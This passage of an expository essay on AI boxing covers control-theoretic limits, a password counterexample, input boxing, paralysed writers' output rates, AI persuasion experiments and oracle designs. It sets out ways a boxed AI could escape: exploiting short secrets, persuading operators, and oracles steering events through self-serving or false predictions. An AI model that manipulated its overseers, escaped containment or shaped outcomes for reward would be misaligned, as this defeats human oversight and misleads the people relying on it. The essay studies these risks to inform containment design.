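An observation changes how likely each state is when the controller acts. The proof therefore works only if ΔH_open is the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, which is how Touchette and Lloyd define it in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). This maximum can be far larger than the reduction a blind controller could achieve from the actual starting distribution.

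The bound also concerns uncertainty, not success. Suppose a machine has one of eight equally likely faults, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A technician who diagnoses and repairs it leaves it in one known state, but so does a vandal who smashes it without looking. If smashing the machine is a possible action, ΔH_open is already 3 bits, and the bound no longer implies that the technician needed to observe anything.

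The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a similar question about steering towards chosen goals. In his setup, an agent receives a random goal G, written as a string of bits, and observes a fact O about its environment. It uses both to choose an action A, and the outcome Y depends on A and O. Wentworth measured the agent's optimisation by I(G; Y), which is how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. The observer could learn the whole goal if the agent can bring about whatever the goal specifies, and nothing if the agent has no influence on the outcome.

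If an agent observes nothing, the largest possible I(G; Y) is the channel capacity from its actions to the outcome, as in empowerment. If it observes O, the maximum is the capacity from its policies to the outcome. Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could raise this maximum by at most n bits.

The lamp fits the conjecture. If we write "on" and "press" as 1 and "off" and "don't press" as 0, the lamp's final state is

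Y = A xor O,

which is 1 when A and O differ and 0 when they match. A blind agent cannot influence how likely Y is to be 1, so its maximum is zero. An agent that sees the lamp can copy O to turn it off or do the opposite of O to turn it on. Its maximum is one bit, so one bit of observation has added exactly one bit.

The conjecture is false. Wentworth accepted a counterexample that grew out of suggestions by Yair Halberstadt. In it, a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The agent sends a guess at the password together with a message. The outcome Y is the message if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong. An agent that doesn't know the password guesses correctly with probability 2^−50, so its messages convey about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that knows the password can convey about a million bits, so fifty bits of observation have added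 almost a million bits of control.

Most of the gain comes from the last few bits of the password, because each additional bit the agent knows doubles its chance of guessing the rest. With 30 of the 50 bits, the agent conveys about one bit on average. With 40 it conveys nearly 1,000, and with 49 about half a million. An observed bit can also more than double an agent's control, as in the lamp example, where a single bit raised it from none to some.

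### Whether the two results conflict

Wentworth's counterexample does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits how much an agent can reduce uncertainty about the final state. Wentworth instead measures how many final states the agent can choose between. The outcome is almost certain to be zero if the agent lacks the password, and certain to be whatever message the agent wanted if it has the password. There is almost no uncertainty about the outcome in either case, but the password gives the agent an enormous range of choice.

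Suppose instead that the channel leads to a memory with a million random bits, and that a wrong password leaves them unchanged. An agent that knows the password can overwrite the memory with any message, which removes a million bits of uncertainty after observing only 50. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open covers every possible starting distribution, including one in which a blind agent's guess is certain to be right. A blind agent could also remove a million bits in that case, so the theorem allows up to 1,000,050.

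Touchette and Lloyd summarise their result as a limit of one additional bit of control for each bit gathered. The memory example shows that this limit does not hold relative to what a blind agent could do from the same starting point, although the summary is easy to misread that way.

Even so, no observation can raise I(G; Y) above nb bits for n uses of a b-bit channel, the same limit that applies to empowerment. An agent that can type only 500 bits has to use 50 of them for the password, which leaves 450 for the message. The counterexample is dramatic because the agent's output channel is very wide but locked without the password.

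One reply to the counterexample is that the password can open the million-bit channel only if somebody has already built both the channel and the lock, much as somebody built the tidying robot. A critic of the example argued that the world as a whole does not work like a lock, because if it did, a short formula or gesture could have massive results, as in magic.

The reply is right about where the power comes from, but it offers little reassurance about a boxed agent surrounded by people. We deliberately surround ourselves with things that short secrets unlock, such as bank accounts, safes and computer networks. They are useful because a small amount of information gives the right person control over a great deal, but they usually work for anyone who has the secret.

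### Limiting what the agent knows

If an agent can do so much with a few bits of knowledge, a box might restrict what the agent knows instead of what it says. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon, of the research group Convergence Analysis, call this input boxing. Chalmers had also wanted to limit what went into the box, but Shovelain and Mckernon hoped to use Touchette and Lloyd's theorem to derive a quantitative limit that would apply however intelligent the agent was.

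Shovelain and Mckernon track how much information the agent has about its surroundings. The total starts with what the designers built in, rises as the agent observes and falls as it uses up information by acting. Each action requires a minimum amount of information, so the agent cannot escape if the designers keep it below the minimum for the easiest escape. To be safe, they assume that the agent can already extract everything its information implies, so better reasoning would gain it nothing.

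They admit that controlling the agent's observations is hard in practice. A crude camera meant to receive only instructions might also pick up vibrations from nearby voices, magnetic fields or background radiation. This is the reverse of Lampson's worry that programs would send messages through unintended channels.

Shovelain and Mckernon answer the password counterexample by arguing that a password is useful only because it lets the agent gather or unlock further information, which their box also restricts. They say the immediate value of any piece of information cannot exceed that information plus what the agent already knew. This argument would work against a password to a library, where the agent must read the books before it can use them, but it fails against Wentworth's example, in which the agent sends the password and the message together and never has to learn anything else. The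 million bits in the message come from the agent's goal, not its observations, so restricting observations doesn't reduce them.

The agent must also know that the lock exists and how it works, but this knowledge may take only a few sentences. The definition of input boxing still holds, since an agent that lacks the information for an escape cannot reliably carry one out. However, the minimum information needed depends on the surroundings and may be very small, and there is no known way to calculate it for a real building with real staff. A lucky guess might also succeed with less information than that.

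Another problem with the idea that acting uses up information is that some information can be used repeatedly. A password opens the same lock until somebody changes it, and a law of nature stays true however often it is used. Information about a changing system does go out of date, so a batter who knows where the last ball went still has to watch the next one.

General laws are the hardest test for input boxing because they are short to state and useful in a huge number of situations. Suppose chemists have 4,096 candidate catalysts for making ammonia, and only one works well. Identifying it takes 12 bits, and every ammonia plant can then use that information for as long as people want fertiliser or explosives. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take only a few lines to write, and an agent that could work out all their consequences would have much of what it needs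 to design electronics.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not limit the value of learning such laws. It assumes that the effect of each action on each state is fixed, and it measures information about the state, whereas a law describes how actions lead to effects. If we treated the law as an unknown part of the state, it would behave like the password. The blind baseline would include an agent that happened to guess the right law, so the bound would permit an enormous gain from a few observed bits.

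Defenders of a one-for-one limit can reply that a law does nothing until someone applies it, and each application needs local facts. Making ammonia, for example, requires knowing that a particular tank contains the right gases and that they are pure enough. If we count all these facts, the information used may grow roughly in proportion to the ammonia produced.

That may be a reasonable description of the whole industry, but it does not help to box an agent, because the local facts never have to enter the box. The agent can name the catalyst and leave the plant's staff to measure what is in the tanks. Input boxing would therefore most hinder tasks that need a steady supply of fresh facts, such as flying a plane. Shovelain and Mckernon mention Deric Cheng's suggestion to let the agent act only on information at least 24 hours old. This delay would make the agent useless for trading stocks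 on the latest prices but would barely hinder its work in chemistry.

A strict limit on the number of bits would also exclude most useful work. A 100-character question can carry 500 bits, ten times as many as the password and more than enough to identify the catalyst. Large language models learn from so much text that they would exceed any such limit during training.

Shovelain and Mckernon therefore also consider restricting only hazardous information, meaning whatever the agent would need for a dangerous plan. They accept that this gives up the guarantee, because someone must correctly decide which facts are hazardous. This version is probably more useful, especially for secrets. A law of nature leaves traces in many kinds of data, so a good enough reasoner might infer it even if its designers had removed every physics textbook. But a randomly chosen password leaves traces only where people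 have stored or used it. An agent that has seen none of those places has a one in 2^50 chance of guessing the password on the first attempt, however intelligent it is.

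## What people with very little output can achieve

The human brain is nearly a boxed agent in the sense used here, although nobody designed its restrictions. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews most of a century of measurements of the information going in and out of the brain. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. People who have lost almost all movement put out far less than 10 bits per second, so their lives give some idea of what a mind can do through a very narrow channel.

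### The rate of human behaviour

Zheng and Meister's simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The 32-symbol keyboard described earlier could carry five bits per character, but only if every string of symbols were equally likely. Human typists rely on the predictability of text and slow down sharply when copying random characters. A computer program would not slow down, so the figure of 10 bits per second applies to human typing, and a boxed program could send much more information through the same keyboard.

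The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task as information. It leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, which makes no difference to the text, as well as yawns and blinks.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate, because people also memorise information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's Cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record solve took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits per second, close to the typist's rate. A record holder in card memorisation learned the order of a shuffled pack, which is about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

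Ten bits per second is a round figure for rates that vary a good deal. Zheng and Meister list tasks from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Spoken English at 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits per second by the method used for the typist, but they also list a study of speech in 17 languages that found 39. That study measured how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it, so its figure includes much that a listener following the whole sentence could have guessed.

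Each colour-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second to the brain. The brain's input channel is therefore far wider than its very narrow output channel.

A person whose behaviour carries 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day produces about 17 billion bits, or roughly 2 gigabytes, in eighty years. A typical American home can download about 262 million bits per second (New York Times, 2024), so its connection could carry everything a person, even a head of government, chose to do in a lifetime in about a minute.

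Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of movement. According to his university's summary, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that including processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Paradromics, a company developing brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into text or commands, offers a rough calculation of how much higher. It assumes that 14 groups of joints can each take any of 10 positions, ten times a second:

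14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

This calculation treats all positions as equally likely at every moment, although a knee that is bent now will probably still be bent a tenth of a second later. On the other hand, real joints can take far more than ten positions. The calculation is too crude to give the true rate, but it shows how easily a count of movements can exceed 10 bits per second.

People choose what to do at roughly 10 bits per second, while their nerves send many more signals to make the fast corrections that keep the body upright and the hands on target. A boxed AI system that can only type answers can still express choices, but it cannot make such corrections. This makes it comparable to a paralysed person who can still spell out words.

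Jiang, a biomedical engineer, explains the gap in a similar way in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube involves many muscles and constant correction by touch, but it counts as a single choice among a few possible turns. Jiang also points out that the existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they don't show whether the brain forms plans or meanings faster than anyone can express them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who took no part in the research, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit that neural engineering may be unable to bypass. If he is right, a wider output channel would make most people only a little more effective, but there is no reason to expect a computer to have the same limit.

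### Writing with an eyelid, a cheek or an implant

In December 1995, Jean-Dominique Bauby, editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, had a stroke that left him with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis in which the person remains conscious. He could still blink his left eyelid. An editor named Claude Mendibil recited the alphabet to him, starting with the most common letters, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. He dictated a memoir this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, which appeared in March 1997, a few days before he died, and became a bestseller. By the usual account, the book took about 200,000 blinks and an average of two minutes per word.

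Bauby could choose when to blink, so a blink at one of 26 moments picked out one of 26 letters. That would be about 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely. At one bit per letter, the figure Zheng and Meister use for English, a five-letter word every two minutes comes to about 0.04 bits per second, roughly 1/240 of the typist's rate.

Helpers could save Bauby some blinks by guessing the rest of a word, but they sometimes guessed wrong. He recalls that when he started to spell *lunettes*, the French for glasses, his helper asked what he wanted with the moon (*lune*).

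The physicist Stephen Hawking gradually lost movement to motor neurone disease, and a windpipe operation in 1985 ended what remained of his speech. For a while he spelled out words by raising his eyebrows when someone pointed to the right letter on a card. He then got a computer program that let him select words with a hand switch, at up to 15 words a minute, and used it to finish *A Brief History of Time*. When his hand became too weak, he switched to a sensor that detected movements in his cheek. By the early 2010s, he was down to about one word a minute. New software with better word prediction then roughly doubled his speed.

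Brain implants can bypass the muscles. Electrodes record activity in areas of the brain that control movement, and software infers what the person is trying to write or say. Zheng and Meister cite one interface that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute. With a large vocabulary, the speech interface got about a quarter of the words wrong.

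*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card et al., 2025) describes a later system that a paralysed man used at home for nearly two years. He wrote almost two million words with it, at about 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

The table converts all these speeds to bits in the same way as for the typist, so each word per minute counts as 1/12 of a bit per second. Every word is treated as correct.

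| Person or method | Words per minute | Estimated bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bauby, blinking | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Hawking, cheek sensor, early 2010s | 1 | 0.08 |
| Hawking, hand switch | up to 15 | up to 1.3 |
| Implant, intended handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant used at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, intended speech | up to 62 | up to 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator | 160 | 13 |

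Bauby had the lowest rate in the table, but he still wrote a book that millions of people have read. Writing a book slowly doesn't make it any worse for the reader. But none of the paralysed people in the table could have caught a falling cup, no matter how quickly they could choose words.

Machines can partly compensate for a person's limited output. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could steer a powered exoskeleton with a few spoken commands such as "sip beer". The person would choose the action, and the machine would work out the movements.

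Words are also efficient because the listener already knows a lot. Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey rich content when two people share a language, a history and a situation. If Bauby spelled the name of an old friend, he did not need to explain to Mendibil what a friend was. A boxed AI system that can write in a human language benefits from the same shared knowledge, even if it has never met its operator.

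Implants may not speed people up as much as their makers hope. Jiang argues that the early gains come from bypassing damaged nerves and decoding more accurately, but that as the equipment improves, people are increasingly limited by how fast they can form and confirm what they want to say. An implant that records more activity may also pick up words that a person considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. Passing on such words without the person's consent would be a leak in the sense used here.

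### Hawking's cat

In October 2016, while Hawking was still alive, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used him as an example in an argument that great intelligence need not bring power. It comes from a talk on his website Idle Words, *Superintelligence* (2016), in which he imagines Hawking trying to get his cat into a cat carrier. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hawking is far more intelligent than his cat and can study its behaviour as closely as he likes.
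2. He cannot pick the cat up and put it in the carrier.
3. If the cat does not want to go in, nothing that he knows about cats will get it in.
4. A new AI system would be in a similar position, because it would sit on a server without a body and have to talk to people to get what it wanted.
5. An AI system could therefore be far more intelligent than people and still fail to make them do what it wanted.

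Cegłowski adds that a large enough gap in intelligence may be an obstacle. People cannot think like cats, and a vastly more intelligent system might likewise be unable to think like a person.

He gives two further examples that he considers stronger. Albert Einstein could move normally, but he would have needed force rather than intelligence to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and he might have failed. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus that were troubling farmers, but the emus scattered and the soldiers gave up. Even an organised group with better technology can therefore fail against much less intelligent animals.

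*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a 2017 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that much of modern life needs no body. A program with an internet connection can trade shares, send emails, make phone calls and hire people. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The reply adds that people are easier than cats to persuade with words alone, because they cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

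MIRI also replies that Einstein could have trained the cat with rewards, given enough time. On the emus, it replies that the more intelligent side tends to win if the encounters continue. For example, people first fought rats with clubs and cats, and later used traps, poison and birth control.

Cegłowski's argument is weakest where it moves from the cat to people. Hawking's sentences are only noises to the cat, so it behaves much the same whichever one he chooses, like a keeper who files the reservoir agent's messages unread. A carer in the room would respond differently to "please put the cat in the carrier" and "please leave the cat alone". The third premise is therefore true only if Hawking and the cat are alone. Hawking had carers, so he could have got the cat into the carrier by asking one of them.

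However, MIRI's main example does not refute the argument as it applies to a boxed agent. Boxing is meant to deny a program the internet connection and means of payment it would need to open a TaskRabbit account. A boxed program may have only one operator to talk to, and that operator may have orders not to do it any favours. MIRI's reply is still right that people can understand and act on words, so the operator is much more like the carer than the cat.

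Cegłowski's argument is still right that an intelligent speaker's power through words depends on having a listener who is able and willing to act. Hawking could not put the cat in the carrier himself, and if the carer refused, he would have to persuade the carer or find somebody else. Whether a boxed AI system would have such a listener depends partly on how well it can persuade unwilling people.

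### What words alone do to people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion than Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, which ended in release three times out of five. It reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to increase their agreement, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

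The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid to research them. The most persuasive debaters could win up to £1,000.

Compared with the control group, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13. The AI systems also beat the fundraisers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the group.

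A second experiment tested why the AI systems did better. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. They also gave 43 debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what an AI system would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

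With these limits, the AI systems lost their entire advantage over the coached debaters. They still raised agreement by nearly 10 points over the control group, compared with nearly 14 for the systems without limits. Based on average lengths, the limited systems wrote about 350 words per conversation and the others about 1,900. The limited systems kept about 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words.

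Restricting the length and speed of messages reduced the AI systems' persuasive power to about that of a very good human, but it did not make them harmless. 350 words come to roughly 1,750 bits, at about one bit per character. The limited systems wrote about 36 words a minute, slower than the paralysed man who used his implant at home. A system designed to persuade in short messages might have done better, since the AI systems in this experiment were instructed to persuade by providing information, which takes words.

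The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it changed people's minds. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner had made things up. This is a problem for oracles because an operator usually cannot check all of an answer and, on this evidence, may not notice which parts need checking.

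In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders were an AI system and 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Donating part of a small bonus is at least an action, but it is much easier than breaking a rule at work.

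When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants who had talked to the AI system did not give a detectably larger share of a new bonus about four and a half months later. This fading matters in politics, where a campaign has to hold people's support until they vote, but it is less reassuring about a gatekeeper, who needs to be willing only for the few minutes it takes to plug in a cable.

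The experiments also differ from a box in ways that probably made persuasion easier. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose by changing their minds, and most had no training in the subject. An operator who knows that the writer is a boxed AI system, and who has instructions to refuse certain requests, would be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, but such a label is much weaker than a warning that the system may be trying to escape.

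Other differences suggest that a boxed system could be more persuasive than the systems tested. Each conversation was short, whereas an operator might talk to a boxed system every day for months. The systems were commercial models available in 2025 and early 2026, and none had a goal of its own that depended on persuading the participants. The results also cast doubt on Cegłowski's suggestion that a system might be too unlike people to influence them. These systems are already very unlike people, yet they changed people's minds more than the best human debaters did.

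### Advantages that paralysis does not remove

Bauby and Hawking are famous because they succeeded. Many people with similar paralysis have no editor to take dictation and no computer that works for them, and few people outside their families hear about them. The two cases therefore show what is possible through a very narrow channel, but not what is usual.

Both men also had people around them who wanted to help. Mendibil sat through hundreds of thousands of recited letters because she wanted to know what Bauby had to say. Without such a listener, his channel was almost useless. He describes an orderly who switched off a football match on his television at half-time and left, and Bauby had no way to call him back. An operator guarding a boxed AI system might have instructions to act more like the orderly than like Mendibil. Neither man's achievements depended on getting helpers to do something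 they were determined not to do, as an escape from a well-run box would.

Reputation also helped Bauby and Hawking. Bauby had edited a leading magazine, and Hawking was already a professor at Cambridge and a well-known physicist when he lost his voice, so publishers and colleagues had reason to wait for their words before knowing what they would say. A new AI system has no such record. It can acquire one by giving good answers for a few years, but an untrustworthy system could do this as easily as a trustworthy one.

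Paralysed people also keep their legal rights. Bauby could agree to a publishing contract and Hawking could own money and employ carers, so banks, courts and hospitals had duties towards them. A boxed AI system normally owns nothing and cannot enforce a promise. It would need to find a person or company to act for it.

Bauby and Hawking had also moved freely for years before becoming paralysed. They had learned language, made friends and found out how the world responds to what people do. Their cases show that someone who already has this knowledge can use it with very little output. They don't show whether a mind could gain the knowledge without ever having acted, or keep it through complete paralysis. Today's AI systems start with a great deal of knowledge from human writing, so in this respect they are better off than a person paralysed from birth with no way to communicate.

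In other respects, paralysed people are a poor guide because they are less powerful than a boxed AI system might be. Neither Bauby nor Hawking was more intelligent than everyone he dealt with put together, and neither could write 294 words in under a second or talk to thousands of people at once. An AI system may be able to do all of this if its operators let it. They can also give it some of the advantages it lacks. If a company gives a boxed system a budget and tells staff to carry out the system's recommendations unless they see a problem, the system gains money and willing helpers without a wider output channel.

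## When the only permitted action is an answer

People ask an oracle questions to decide what to do, so its answers change what they do. If a company asks which of two suppliers is more reliable, it may move a contract from one to the other because of the answer. Answering is therefore an action, although it relies on someone else to carry it out. Safety depends on whether the oracle has any reason to choose answers for their effects.

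Even an oracle rewarded only for being right may have a reason to influence events through its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an oracle asked to predict a stock's price in a week's time. Traders who hear the answer will act on it, which may make it wrong or make it come true. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence, and the company may fail as a result.

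### Incentive and ability

Everitt and colleagues study this problem with a causal influence diagram, which has one point for the agent's decision, one for its reward and others for the relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Arrows also run from both of these to the reward, which depends on whether the answer matches the state of the world.

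An oracle has the ability to influence the world if arrows lead from its answer to the state of the world. It has an incentive to do so if it could earn more reward by controlling that state. Let V be the agent's expected reward, π its policy and c a way of setting some fact X. The agent has an "intervention incentive" on X if

max V(π, c), over all π and c, is greater than max V(π), over all π.

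Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent making a single decision can have this incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from X to its reward, once any arrows that bring the agent information it cannot use are removed. An ordinary oracle has a path from its answer to the world and another from the world to its reward, so it can have both the ability and the incentive to influence the world. It can have this incentive without any desire for power, because it can more easily be right about a future it has helped to bring about.

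### Predictions that make themselves true

If f(x) is what happens after an oracle announces the prediction x, the prediction is self-confirming when f(x) = x. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the broader term "performative" for any prediction that influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Performative predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely self-defeating predictions are when investors trust the oracle.

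One might expect an oracle that is rewarded for accuracy to look for a self-confirming prediction, but it can sometimes do better with a false one. Suppose a new restaurant has a 70% chance of surviving its first year if nobody hears a prediction. If the oracle announces a chance of q, customers and lenders react, and the real chance becomes

p = 0.6 + 0.2q.

At the end of the year, the builders count survival as 1 and closure as 0, and penalise the oracle by the square of the difference between this result and q. The expected penalty is

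p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The self-confirming prediction is 75%, but the oracle does best by announcing 83%, which is wrong. The exaggeration makes the restaurant's survival more certain, which lowers the p(1 − p) part of the oracle's penalty by more than the error adds. Perdomo and colleagues show the same thing with a biased coin. They call a prediction like 75% "performatively stable", because it is the best response to the situation it creates, and one like 83% "performatively optimal", because it has the lowest penalty when its own effects are included.

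In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways a predictor can reduce its errors. It can learn how the world works, or it can steer the world towards what it predicts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never end in a self-confirming prediction.

Requiring predictions to be self-confirming would rule out the exaggeration, but more than one prediction may be self-confirming. If depositors trust an oracle completely, a bank may collapse if the oracle predicts collapse and survive if it predicts survival. Both predictions would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle announces, and whatever does determine it also decides whether the bank survives. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, identifies the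 problem as the oracle's ability to choose among several self-consistent reports. Influence alone is not a problem, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by it.

An oracle with a record of accurate predictions may be influencing the events it predicts, not only learning about them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively shape events and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Retraining a system until its predictions are stable also does not guarantee that they are good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable predictions produce the largest possible error.

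It is harder to say how far a predictor would go. *Predicting perverse donors* suggests that this depends on whether strange outcomes are more self-confirming than ordinary ones, and on whether the system can search well enough to find the predictions that would produce them. A system that extrapolates from past data may never find such a prediction, but one that models its readers in detail might, and it would also be the most useful to consult.

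### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for this problem. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximizes only its reward, and that at least one answer would get it released and earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its builders could switch it off before anyone read its answers, but it would then have no incentive to make them useful.

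Their counterfactual oracle avoids this by rewarding only answers that nobody reads:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, a random event E erases the answer before anyone sees it.
4. If E happens, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
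5. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. People read the answer only after that.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F given E, the oracle's expected reward under this rule is

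−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²],

where Var(F | E) is the variance of F when E happens, a measure of how unpredictable F is in that case. When E happens, nobody has read the answer, so o cannot affect F. The oracle can change only the term (m − o)², and it does best by making this zero. Its best answer is thus o = m, the value it would expect if nobody ever heard the prediction. An answer that persuaded somebody to release the oracle would earn nothing, because the oracle gets no reward for answers that people read.

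Everitt and colleagues describe the same design as a choice between two diagrams. When people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world, but no arrows lead to its reward, so it has no incentive to. When the builders reward the answer instead, the oracle has an incentive to influence the world but cannot, because no arrow leads from the answer to the world. For this to work, the oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it could tell that they would, every answer would earn zero, and it would have no incentive to give a true one.

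Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people saw did not, because it was predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen the prediction.

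Consider the company with an undisturbed profit of 6. If the oracle publishes a prediction of x, the company makes

f(x) = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company then makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming prediction satisfies x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would predict 10.5 and be exactly right, and the company would make 75% more than it would have without a prediction.

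Nobody has to intend this result. If the builders start with a prediction of 6 and keep replacing it with the latest actual profit, the predictions go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and approach 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that predictions do not affect outcomes too strongly. In this example, raising the prediction by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. If it raised the profit by more than 1, the predictions would move further from the stable point each time.

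By design, the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the answer can be wrong once people do read it. An investor could correct for this only by knowing how the market would react to the prediction. But the design works well for warnings. If the oracle predicts that a dam will fail, engineers can repair the dam and prevent the failure. An oracle rewarded for published predictions that come true would have an incentive to withhold a warning that people would act on.

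The design has practical limits. The automatic system must be able to find out the true answer without anyone having seen the prediction. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. The oracle also learns slowly. At an erasure rate of 1%, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons.

If people react to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict what will happen after they read the second oracle's answer. The design therefore works only if both answers are erased. One laboratory could arrange this, but it would be much harder for competing banks that each have their own oracle.

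Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the design with a familiar kind of machine learning, in which the erased episodes are the training data. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme in which people check and train on a random subset of a system's decisions, chosen after the system has made them. This similarity to ordinary training makes the counterfactual oracle easier to build than it first appears, but it also means that the safety argument is subject to a general uncertainty about training. The reward scheme determines which behaviour training reinforces, but a system could behave well in training while pursuing a goal that extends beyond training.

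### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the oracle can say. Its builders list the allowed answers, including only those they believe could not lead to the oracle's release. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the builders could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. That length would be hard to estimate because it depends on what is outside the box. If a 50-bit password protects something important, the shortest dangerous message could be 50 bits or less.

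Suppose that L is a list of stocks, and that the oracle has to name the one that will do best over the next week. If r is the rank of the stock it names and |L| is the number of stocks, its reward could be

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best stock and 0 for the worst. People hear this answer and may buy the stock, so the oracle can earn the full reward by naming one that will come first only because the oracle named it. With 32 stocks, the answer carries five bits. That is probably too little to arrange an escape, but it is enough to send money to any of the 32 companies.

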